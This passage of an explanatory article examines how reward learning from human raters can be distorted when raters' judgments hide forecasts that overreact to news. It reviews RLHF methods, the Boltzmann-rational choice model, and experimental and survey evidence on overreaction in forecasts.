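# Reward learning from human raters who overreact when they predict outcomes

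## How human judgments become a reward, and where forecasts enter

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from people's judgments or behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the goal as a reward, a number the system receives after each action, and the system learns to maximise the total. In chess the reward is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, let alone for giving good advice, so engineers collect people's judgments and fit the reward to them.

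A rater is anyone whose comparisons, scores, corrections or demonstrations are used to fit the reward. Many of a rater's judgments are implicit forecasts, because whoever rates a piece of advice has to guess what will happen to somebody who follows it. People making such guesses often overreact to news, changing their predictions more than the evidence warrants. Standard methods don't account for this, because they treat a rater's mistakes as random scatter around a correct judgment. Nobody seems to have measured overreaction in a working pool of raters, so the concern is an inference from separate research on forecasts and ratings.

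*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as the rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation, or how likely it is to take each one. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model and the action is the text it produces. In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward over a stretch of behaviour, often with later rewards discounted. The value of a situation is the return expected from then on under a given policy. A chess position with a forced win has a high value although no reward has arrived yet, so estimating that value means making a prediction.

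### Learning from comparisons

The standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. Raters could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. Contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair.

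The researchers then trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict a reward for each step of a clip, so that the clips people preferred tended to have higher totals. A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, and raters then compared clips of the new behaviour. After 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. The team asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

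Language models are trained in much the same way. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions, collect preferences between its answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes fitting the reward model as learning to imitate human evaluations. Human labels cover only a small part of the behaviour they influence. Christiano and colleagues, for example, collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, and the reward model scored the rest. Any systematic error in the labels therefore spreads to behaviour that no rater has looked at.

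Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several methods used in "post-training", along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers can use verifiable rewards instead of a rater's opinion when a result can be checked, as in much of mathematics and programming. RLHF is now used largely for tasks whose results are hard to check.

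### Learning from behaviour

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. In an example from the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert supplies routes through a city. The algorithm searches for a reward that best explains the expert's choices, and a machine can then use that reward to plan new routes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model captured how travellers trade traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24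 per cent.

Demonstrating a task takes more skill than comparing attempts at it. A rater can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform one. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that it is hard to produce a system better than its demonstrator using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. To narrow the possibilities, researchers commonly assume that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. For example, if a driver takes the coast road because she wrongly thinks the motorway is jammed, an algorithm that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she likes the coast.

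Researchers can also assume the reward and infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume the reward (1 for winning the game, 0 otherwise), so they used the direction of the serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. Behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs, so an analyst needs to know something about one to infer the other.

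### The Boltzmann-rational model

Whether the data are comparisons or routes, the algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model. It makes the better option the likelier choice, with a probability that rises smoothly with its advantage in true reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the true rewards of the two options, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably people choose the better one. If β = 1 and A is worth one unit more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so a rater picks A in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. With a gap of two units, the rater picks A in about 88. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either option, whatever the gap, and as β grows the rater comes closer to always picking the better one.

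For pairs of options, the formula with β = 1 is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve to predict how often one player beats another from the difference in their points. Economists derived it in their own work on choice and call it the logit model.

To learn a reward, the algorithm applies the formula in reverse, working from choices to rewards. If raters pick A 73 times in 100, the natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is about 1, so β times the reward gap must be about 1. With many options and many pairs, the algorithm looks for the set of rewards that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only gaps matter, since adding ten units to every option changes nothing. The algorithm also can't determine β and the size of the gap separately from the choices, since a gap of 1 with β = 1 fits them as well as a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. Kaufmann and colleagues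 point out that estimating β requires calibration questions whose true rewards are already known. Most practitioners fix β at 1.

The model follows from assuming that the rater perceives each option's reward with random noise added, drawn from the same distribution for both options, and picks whichever looks larger. Mistakes are then common when the two rewards are close and rare when they are far apart, and they don't systematically favour either option. The better option wins more than half the time for any β above zero, so given enough comparisons, the majority is right about every pair, and collecting more labels corrects the raters' errors.

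Christiano and colleagues found this too generous even for two-second clips. People sometimes make mistakes on obvious pairs, so the team added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%. These random errors pull choices towards 50–50, but they can never make the rater choose the worse option more than half the time.

If most raters share a bias towards the same kind of wrong answer, extra labels only make the algorithm more certain of that answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that using one value of β for all comparisons assumes that departures from the true reward are uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases produce departures in a particular direction. Tuning that single β would not help much either, because a smaller value moves the predicted preferences closer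 to 50/50 but never reverses them.

There is decent evidence that real labels contain errors of both kinds. Kaufmann and colleagues report that hired raters in one instruction-following project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The disagreement could come from noise or from honest differences of taste. They also cite work in which raters favoured assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without outside help. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because raters who share a bias will agree with each other.

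The formula's most important assumption for forecasts is that r is the true reward, disturbed by noise. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes, a person who fitted the model perfectly would have to estimate the reward, or the value of each action, perfectly. That may be a tolerable idealisation when the person can see the reward, but it is a much stronger assumption when the reward lies in the future.

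### Which judgments contain a forecast

A rater who checks that 17 × 24 = 408 has all the necessary information on the page. The rater may make a mistake, but whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on future events.

Rating advice often requires predicting its outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that in many settings the helpfulness RLHF raters must assess depends on what happens after the user acts on the text, rather than on the text itself. Raters don't yet know what will happen, so they supply what the paper calls a foresight value, which is the utility they expect given their own prediction of the outcome. Formally, this is an average over the rater's beliefs about the state of the world. If those beliefs are wrong, the rating will be off too, even if the rater is careful and wants the right things.

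The same is true of plans and of unfinished behaviour, though it is less obvious for unfinished behaviour because a video clip looks like a record of something that already happened. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash has not yet happened in the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still choose the second clip, which seems right.

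The standard method, from Christiano and colleagues onwards, adds up only the rewards inside the clip, a sum called the partial return. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people go by a bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the believed value of the place where the clip ends. The believed value is the future reward that the rater expects from there, correctly or not.

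They illustrate this with a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A rater who thinks the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right will approve of a step to the left, while one who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer a clip in which the robot goes the other way. The raters give opposite labels even though both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

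As evidence that raters look ahead like this, Marklund and Van Roy cite a remark by Christiano and colleagues that the reward they had learned favoured behaviour usually followed by high reward. This is weak support, because the remark concerns runs whose 1,400 labels came from a program that compared the rewards actually earned in each clip. The human data are more persuasive. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues saw raters reward any progress towards overtaking another car. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that a model that counts how good the start and end positions are predicted them better than the partial return did. Both results show that raters look ahead, but not that they do it badly.

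Many rating tasks mix the two kinds of judgment. A reviewer can check today whether a piece of code passes its tests, but must forecast whether colleagues will be able to maintain it. To identify forecasts, someone writing rating instructions can ask whether any later event could show that the label was wrong.

### A worked case: two pieces of study advice

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A chatbot gives a student two pieces of study advice, and a rater has to say which will lead to the higher test score next week. Advice A might be to cram from old papers, and advice B to practise a little every day. Each raises this week's score, but part of the gain then fades.

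Persistence, written ρ, is the share of a deviation from average that remains one period later. If ρ is 0.2, a fifth of this week's gain over the average remains next week.

| | Lift this week | Persistence (ρ) | True gain next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 12 points | 0.2 | 2.4 points |
| Advice B | 6 points | 0.8 | 4.8 points |

One point is worth one unit of reward, β = 1, and only next week counts. The true rewards are therefore 2.4 for A and 4.8 for B, a gap of 2.4. A Boltzmann-rational rater who forecasts both gains correctly chooses B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.4)), or about 0.92. The learning algorithm recovers the gap from enough such choices, and a policy trained on that reward will recommend daily practice.

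Suppose the rater can see this week's lifts, 12 and 6, but must forecast how much of each will last. Her implied persistence is the value that would produce her forecasts, and it may not equal the actual 0.2 for cramming or 0.8 for daily practice. If the striking 12-point jump leads her to expect too much of it to last, she will overrate A, and if the error is large enough, she will prefer A to B. The formula has no term for her forecast, so the algorithm will attribute that preference to the reward.

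## What experiments and surveys show about overreaction in forecasts

The rater in the study-advice example overreacts if she expects too much of a 12-point jump to last. Economists have measured this kind of error with experiments and surveys. In experiments, they generate the numbers that people forecast, so they know the true persistence and can compare it with the persistence that the forecasts imply. In surveys, they follow professional forecasters, who know their subject and have more at stake, but nobody knows the true persistence of inflation or exactly what each forecaster had read.

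### An experiment with known persistence

The clearest evidence comes from Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, who asked people to predict numbers produced by a computer. Each number was a fixed share of the one before, plus a random shock:

next value = ρ × current value + shock

The shocks average zero, so the best forecast of the next value is ρ times the current one. Suppose the current value is 50. If ρ is 0, the current value carries no information about the next one, and the best forecast is 0. If ρ is 0.2, the best forecast is 10. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is 50.

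For the baseline experiment in the 2021 version of their paper, Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people in February 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each person to one of six values of ρ and told participants only that they were dealing with a "stable random process". Participants saw 40 past values on a chart and then forecast for 40 rounds, each time predicting the next two values before the next one appeared. They received $1.80 plus a bonus for accuracy. The best possible forecaster could expect a bonus of about $5, and the average participant earned $3.34.

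The researchers estimated the implied persistence by regressing people's forecasts on the latest value they had seen. If people forecast correctly, this estimate equals ρ.

| True persistence (ρ) | Participants | Implied persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 39 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.99 |

People adjusted their forecasts to the persistence of the series, but not nearly enough. When the series had no persistence, a value of 50 raised the average forecast by 22 or 23 points, though it should have had no effect. At ρ = 0.2, forecasts responded about three times as strongly as they should have. At ρ = 0.8, they responded only about 14% too strongly, and for the random walk they didn't overreact.

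The figure for zero persistence differs slightly between versions. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, gave about 0.4. In the internet appendix to the published article, Afrouzi and colleagues repeat the 2021 figures for the four middle levels and estimate a response of 0.45 at zero persistence, using a regression that also includes the previous value. Each level had only about 30 people, but each person made 40 forecasts of the next value, and the standard errors for the middle levels are between 0.02 and 0.06.

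A simple regression on the values that participants had already seen recovers roughly the true ρ, so lack of data doesn't explain the result. The pattern was much the same for men and women, older and younger participants, and those with and without a college education. The screen showed participants their own earlier forecast as a grey dot, which might have influenced them, but removing the dot hardly changed the result (0.62 with it and 0.63 without it at ρ = 0.2).

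The team also tested people who know some statistics, giving the task in March 2018 to 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science, with ρ at either 0.2 or 0.6. They told 110 of the students exactly what kind of process it was, but not the value of ρ, and gave the other 94 the vague description. At ρ = 0.2, implied persistence was 0.65 for the informed students and 0.56 for the others. At ρ = 0.6, it was 0.88 and 0.86. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both groups overreacted about as much as the workers on Mechanical Turk. This suggests that hiring cleverer raters may not solve the problem. The result is less informative about subject experts, who may know from experience how long a particular effect lasts.

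People overreact more when they forecast further ahead. The correct response to the latest value is ρ^h for a forecast h steps ahead, so with ρ = 0.6 it falls to 0.36 at two steps, 0.08 at five and 0.006 at ten. In follow-up experiments, participants made forecasts five and ten steps ahead, and their responses shrank too slowly. In one later group, pooled over all levels of persistence, the response to the latest value was too large by 0.15 at one step and by 0.21 at two.

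*Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback* (Linta, 2026) reports a later, similar experiment with 45 rounds. People again overreacted, and did so more when the series had no persistence than when it had a lot. The bias was smaller in groups where the average forecast pushed the outcome in the opposite direction, and participants knew about this effect. Researchers have also given the original task to language models.

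### Professional forecasters, one by one and on average

Professionals who know their subject may not behave like people guessing at dots on a screen. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) studied two long-running American surveys, each with around 40 forecasters at a time. The surveys provided a total of 22 series of forecasts for variables such as growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates.

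Since the true process was unknown, the researchers regressed the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) on the latest revision of the forecast. The slope is the error-revision coefficient, b. If people respond correctly to news, their revisions don't predict their errors, and b is zero. If b is −0.22, a forecaster who raises her forecast by one percentage point ends up, on average, 0.22 points too high, which means she overreacted. A positive b indicates underreaction. The same regression would work on raters who forecast an outcome twice.

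Bordalo and colleagues ran it on individual forecasts and also on the consensus, which is the average of all forecasts made at the time.

| Series | b for individuals | b for the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | −0.22 | 0.56 |
| Industrial production | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| State and local government consumption | −0.43 | 0.63 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| AAA corporate bond rate | −0.22 | −0.01 |
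| Unemployment rate | 0.34 | 0.82 |

Individual forecasters overreacted in 14 of the 22 series, and the result was significant at least at the 10% level in 12 of those. But they underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates. The consensus forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 series.

Careless forecasts can make b negative even without overreaction, because a forecast that is too high by accident produces both a large upward revision and a negative error. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions of the forecast for one quarter with errors in the forecast for another, and b was still negative. They also considered whether forecasters exaggerate to get noticed, but the bias appears in the survey whose members are anonymous. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) found that the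 individual coefficients for inflation forecasts are unstable, which none of the standard theories they tested would predict. I would therefore trust the general direction of these results more than any single coefficient.

Individual forecasters can overreact even while their average forecast underreacts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a quantity is about to rise by 10 units, and each of many forecasters gets a private, noisy hint of the change. The hints average 10, but each is so unreliable that a forecaster should raise her forecast by only 40% of her hint. The forecasters use 60%. A forecaster whose hint is 15 raises her forecast by 9 when she should have raised it by 6, so she overreacts. The average forecast rises by 60% of the average hint, which is 6, while the quantity rises by 10. The average moves too little because pooling the hints cancels their noise, and someone who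 saw them all could justifiably raise the forecast by the full 10.

If every forecaster instead gets the same hint, as noisy as before, the right response is still 40%, and everyone still uses 60%. A hint of 15 then raises every forecast, and therefore the average, by 9 instead of 6. Averaging a thousand forecasts doesn't help, because the forecasters share both the noise in the hint and the excessive response to it.

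Bordalo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the total amount of information stays the same but more of it is public, the individual coefficient doesn't change and the consensus coefficient falls. That fits the bond rates in the table, where everybody can see the market price and the consensus shows almost no underreaction.

Some average forecasts do overreact. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, built an index of expected long-term earnings growth for the companies in the S&P 500 and found that good news makes even this aggregate too optimistic. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied average forecasts of growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries. Revisions were too small at horizons of a year or less and too large at two years or more. The overreaction for years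 six to ten was more than double that for year five.

Raters who compare the same two answers are more like the forecasters with a shared hint. Their different background knowledge works like private information and may cancel some of the error. But they all see any striking detail in an answer, and if it misleads one rater, it will probably mislead most of the others in the same direction.

### Which model of the bias fits

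Correcting for overreaction requires a formula for it, and economists have several. The formulas give mostly similar predictions for series with high persistence, so it is more useful to test them on series with low persistence.

The oldest formulas look only at past values. Under adaptive expectations, the forecast is a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast:

F = (1 − δ) × latest value + δ × previous forecast

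Under extrapolative expectations, it is the latest value plus some multiple φ of the latest change:

F = latest value + φ × (latest value − value before)

Neither formula contains ρ, so people who followed them would make nearly the same forecasts whether the series was persistent or not.

Diagnostic expectations start from the correct forecast and exaggerate the news:

F = E_now + θ(E_now − E_before)

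A person who overreacts forecasts E_now + θ(E_now − E_before), where E_now is the correct forecast given current information, E_before is the correct forecast before the latest news, and θ is the degree of exaggeration. If the correct forecast rises from 10 to 14 and θ is 0.5, the person forecasts 16. The formula is based on the idea that people give too much weight to outcomes that the news has made more likely, even if those outcomes are still unlikely. After a good earnings report, for example, investors give too much weight to the possibility that the company will become a giant. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that θ is about 0.5 on average in their survey data.

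Diagnostic expectations predict no overreaction when ρ is 0, although the experiment found the most overreaction in that case. When ρ is 0, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, so the correct forecast never changes, E_now equals E_before, and there is no change in the forecast to exaggerate.

Afrouzi and colleagues propose a fourth model, based on the effort of recalling past data. The correct forecast h steps ahead is a mixture of the latest value and the long-run average:

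F = ρ^h × latest value + (1 − ρ^h) × long-run average

People in this model know ρ but are unsure of the long-run average. They first guess that it equals the latest value, because that comes to mind most easily. Recalling older values would improve the guess, but it takes effort, so they stop early and their estimate still puts weight w on the latest value. When the true average is zero, their forecast's response to the latest value is ρ^h + (1 − ρ^h)w instead of the correct ρ^h.

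The share w depends on the persistence ρ and the forecast horizon h. It equals (c / (1 − ρ^h)²)^(1/(1+γ)), up to a maximum of 1, where c reflects how difficult recall is and γ sets how quickly that difficulty rises. When persistence is low or the horizon is long, the long-run average matters more to the forecast, so people make more effort to recall it and w falls, but not far enough to remove the bias.

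Putting the parameters that Afrouzi and colleagues fitted to their data into the first three formulas gives these predictions for implied persistence one step ahead:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the experiment | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive (δ = 0.17) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Extrapolative (φ = −0.07) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Diagnostic (θ = 0.34) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
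| Costly recall | w | 0.2 + 0.8w | 0.8 + 0.2w |

At ρ = 0.8 the models differ little. At ρ = 0 the backward-looking formulas predict far too much overreaction, while diagnostic expectations predict none. The costly recall model can match all the measured values below ρ = 1 with w between 0.45 and 0.63.

The costly-recall model was designed to fit these data, so other tests, such as forecasts at longer horizons, matter more. A simpler theory is that people use too high a value of ρ, but the effect of that error should fade as they look further ahead. If someone treated ρ as 0.6, a change in the latest value would move her ten-step forecast by less than 1% of that change, whereas real forecasters still responded strongly. In the costly-recall model, the response at long horizons approaches w instead of zero. After being fitted only to one-step forecasts, the model closely predicted the forecasts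 for two, five and ten steps ahead.

In another test, researchers tried to change what people had in mind. One group saw a red line on the chart at zero, the true long-run average. Another had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making each forecast. In the comparison group, forecasts were 0.15 too sensitive to the latest value. The red line reduced this by 0.12 on average, and the click by 0.15. Even such small changes to the screen removed most of the bias, though the standard errors are sizeable (about 0.05).

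Costly recall has the best support of the four, at least for simple series of numbers. Diagnostic expectations remain popular because they need only one extra parameter and work acceptably for persistent series. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) revised them so that overreaction is stronger for weak signals and long horizons. In the experiment, the adaptive, extrapolative and diagnostic models all left more than half of the variation in individual forecasts unexplained. Forecasters are noisy as well as biased, so the noise term in the standard model of raters represents a real feature of human judgment.

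### When people underreact

Overreaction is common but far from universal. Afrouzi and colleagues found that stock analysts underreacted for most firms when forecasting the next quarter's sales. Bouchaud and colleagues had earlier found the same for near-term earnings. In the sales data, b was still lower for firms whose sales growth was less persistent.

Laboratory studies of a different task have mostly found underreaction too. In the classic version, the experimenter draws a ball or card from one of two containers and asks which container it came from. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that these studies had nearly always used fairly strong evidence, and ran the task on 500 people with a much wider range of evidence strengths. Participants saw one card from either a green deck, which had more spades,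 or a purple deck, which had more diamonds. If 52% of the green deck and 48% of the purple deck are spades, drawing a spade makes the green deck only 52% likely. People treated very weak evidence like this as if it were about twice as strong as it was. They underreacted when well over 60% of a deck's cards were of its main suit.

Their explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of news points but not how much it should count, so they treat it as moderately strong. As a result, they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans how a basket changed a team's chance of winning. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which matter little, and underreacted in the fourth, when a basket can settle the game. Prices in betting and options markets also showed the pattern. Daily news moved the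 forecasts of the S&P 500 implied by options prices too much when the options had a few months left, but in the last two weeks before they expired the excess disappeared or reversed. The theory assumes that people notice the news and understand its direction, so it won't apply to a rater who overlooks a weak clue.

Whether people overreact also depends on the type of question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found that people underreacted to information when they judged the underlying state of affairs but overreacted to the same information when they forecast future outcomes. In the 2022 version of the paper, the researchers attribute most of the gap to people using different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. A rater could plausibly face either task. "Does this answer come from a competent programmer?" is a question about an underlying state,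 while "Will this code cause trouble next year?" calls for a forecast.

Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, try to explain all of this through limited attention. They showed people the profits of an imaginary company, varying the persistence (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9), the size of the latest shock and the horizon. Some participants judged whether the company was good or bad, and others forecast its profits. By their estimates, the forecasters gave 40% weight to the true persistence and 60% to a default of 0.9 they already had in mind, so they would treat a true persistence of 0.1 as 0.58. People paid much closer attention to the size of the shock, giving it a weight of 80%.

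A large shock that soon fades is weak evidence about the future, but people notice its size and neglect how quickly it fades. Bastianello and Imas found that, in such cases, overreaction can grow with the size of the shock, which does not follow from the simple rule about weak and strong evidence. They also directed people's attention to persistence by asking extra questions about it and having them describe one lasting and one short-lived process from their own experience. People then took better account of persistence in their forecasts but responded less to the size of the shock.

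Bastianello and Imas attribute overreaction to people misjudging persistence, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues, in their theory of costly recall, attribute it to people misjudging the long-run average. Bastianello and Imas avoid the objection about long horizons by assuming that people also partly neglect how far ahead they are forecasting. Both theories predict the most overreaction for distant outcomes and short-lived effects, so someone collecting ratings can look for it there without choosing between the theories.

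*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compares an abstract task about urns with the same sort of task told as a story. People overreacted in every condition. Under one statistical model, they reacted 2.1 times as strongly as they should have for urns and 3.3 times for a story. Under a second model, the figure was about 2.1 for both. The evidence doesn't settle which model is right, though it would be useful to know because chatbots write in prose.

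The same habit can make forecasters underreact at first and overreact later. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (Cai, 2025) shows that economic forecasters tend to assume that the current level will continue. After some shocks, the economy changes slowly, reaches a peak or trough and then recovers. Forecasters who project the current level forward therefore underestimate the shock's effect early on and overestimate it once the recovery is due.

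### When to expect overreaction from a rater

None of these people were rating AI output. Most were predicting numbers, and participants in the main experiment had 40 past values and saw the next result after every forecast. Raters seldom get such a history or such feedback. The implied persistence of 0.62 found in forecasters therefore can't be assumed for raters, but the conditions that make overreaction more or less likely should apply to raters reasonably well.

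Ratings that depend on a prediction are most suspect when an answer has an impressive immediate effect that soon wears off, but raters have to judge it by its consequences months later. For example, a rater may have to judge whether a reply that cheers up an unhappy customer will help keep her as a customer next year. The risk of overreaction is greater if nothing reminds the rater how such customers usually behave, because the rater then has to rely on the latest impression instead of the long-run average. Using several raters will help if they know different things about customers, but it will help much less if they all rely on the same cheerful reply.

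Overreaction is less of a concern when the effect lasts, because a rater who assumes it will persist is about right. If the outcome is near and the evidence is strong, she may well underreact. For instance, a reviewer who sees a program fail an important test might mark it down too little.

People are also likely to underreact to slow effects at first. For example, a rater might judge two fitness plans by their results after one week. A crash diet has taken off three kilos, most of which will come back, while a strength programme has not yet made any visible difference. The rater may expect too much from the diet and too little from the strength programme, and both errors favour the diet.

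## Checking that ratings contain a forecast and measuring the overreaction

Overreaction in forecasts can distort a learned reward only if raters use their forecasts when they rate. Anyone running a rating project therefore needs to know whether ratings change when raters' beliefs about consequences change, and whether those beliefs move too far in response to news. Researchers have tested the first question with planned walking routes and driving videos. Testing the second requires the methods of the forecasting studies, which need to be applied with some care when the forecasters are raters.

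### Changing the belief while keeping the goal

The most direct test is in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, by Shaheen, West and Zhang. They asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, to help a cartoon elf plan a walk across a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The best route on firm ground is short and can pass right beside the holes, but on slippery ground it is better to keep away from them.

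All participants had the same goal of reaching the cookie without falling in. The researchers randomly gave each person a grassy or an icy picture of the ground, and then one of two texts. One text described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, and the other described the tiles as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Neither text recommended a route. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't correct their beliefs by watching it slip or stay upright.

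Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the edge, and gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a planned route by dragging points on it, and intervened by placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. The researchers scored how closely each person's feedback matched the routes that are best on slippery ground, so a higher score means more caution.

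A mediation analysis splits the effect of the text into the part that goes through the measured belief and the part that doesn't. These are the estimates, in standard deviations:

| | Grassy picture | Icy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in caution per unit of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the safe text through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
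| Remaining effect of the safe text | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Its 95% confidence intervals run from −0.92 to −0.29 for the grassy picture and from −0.55 to −0.15 for the icy one. The two effects in each column add up to about one standard deviation, so the text changed the feedback a lot even though the goal stayed the same. An algorithm that assumed everyone knew the true state of the ground would have attributed the difference to what people wanted.

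The researchers found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and interventions. With 211 people, they could have missed a modest difference, but their results don't suggest that switching from comparisons to corrections would remove the problem.

The total effect is more trustworthy than its split into a part explained by belief and a remainder, because the researchers randomised the text and not the belief. People who saw more risk may also have been more cautious for other reasons, although the analysis adjusts for their earlier answers and behaviour. The large remainder could mean that one five-point question measures belief crudely, or that some participants did what they thought they were supposed to do after reading the text. The two texts also differed far more sharply than real raters' beliefs usually would. Since the researchers supplied the beliefs, the trial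 doesn't show how far raters' own beliefs move when they see news.

### Beliefs about what the system will do next

Consequences also depend on the system's ability. A road along a cliff is a good shortcut only if the car steers perfectly. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that raters' beliefs about how well the system will behave after training affect which clip they prefer.

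Their belief-based preference model uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what a given policy would do on average in the same situation. An earlier model, from Knox and colleagues, measures the advantage as if the system will act perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues measure it for the policy that the rater imagines. In the notation used here, the model is

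P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S_A − S_B)))

where S is the sum of the believed advantages of the actions in a clip. Each later step counts for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The curve is the Boltzmann-rational one again, but with the rater's belief in place of the true reward.

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what raters should ideally believe. Their answer is the belief whose labels lead to the best policy that training can reach from the available comparisons. If the system will always be a little clumsy, that may mean rating with clumsiness in mind. They then prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can cost. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, then

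expected return ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

The trained system picks the action that the rater believes is best. An error changes this choice only if it is larger than the gap between the best action and the misjudged one, so a small error often has no effect. If the choice changes, the system loses at most δ each time it visits that situation, and the discounted number of visits can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 20. A refined bound weights each error by how often the system visits the situation, so misjudging a rare situation matters less.

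The proof assumes that comparisons of single steps are noiseless, that the policy stores a separate choice for every situation, and that the values in the ideal belief are the ones the trained policy actually achieves. Large neural networks don't store choices separately, so a label about one situation can change behaviour in others. The bound shows why an error in believed value can matter, but I wouldn't use it to estimate the loss in a real system.

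The team tested the idea with artificial raters on a 7 × 7 grid containing a goal and two cliffs. The trained agent took random actions a fixed share of the time, and a program labelled routes on the assumption of some share, right or wrong. Here are the average returns, with the correct beliefs in bold:

| Share the rater assumed | Really 0 | Really 0.1 | Really 0.3 | Really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
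| 0 | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

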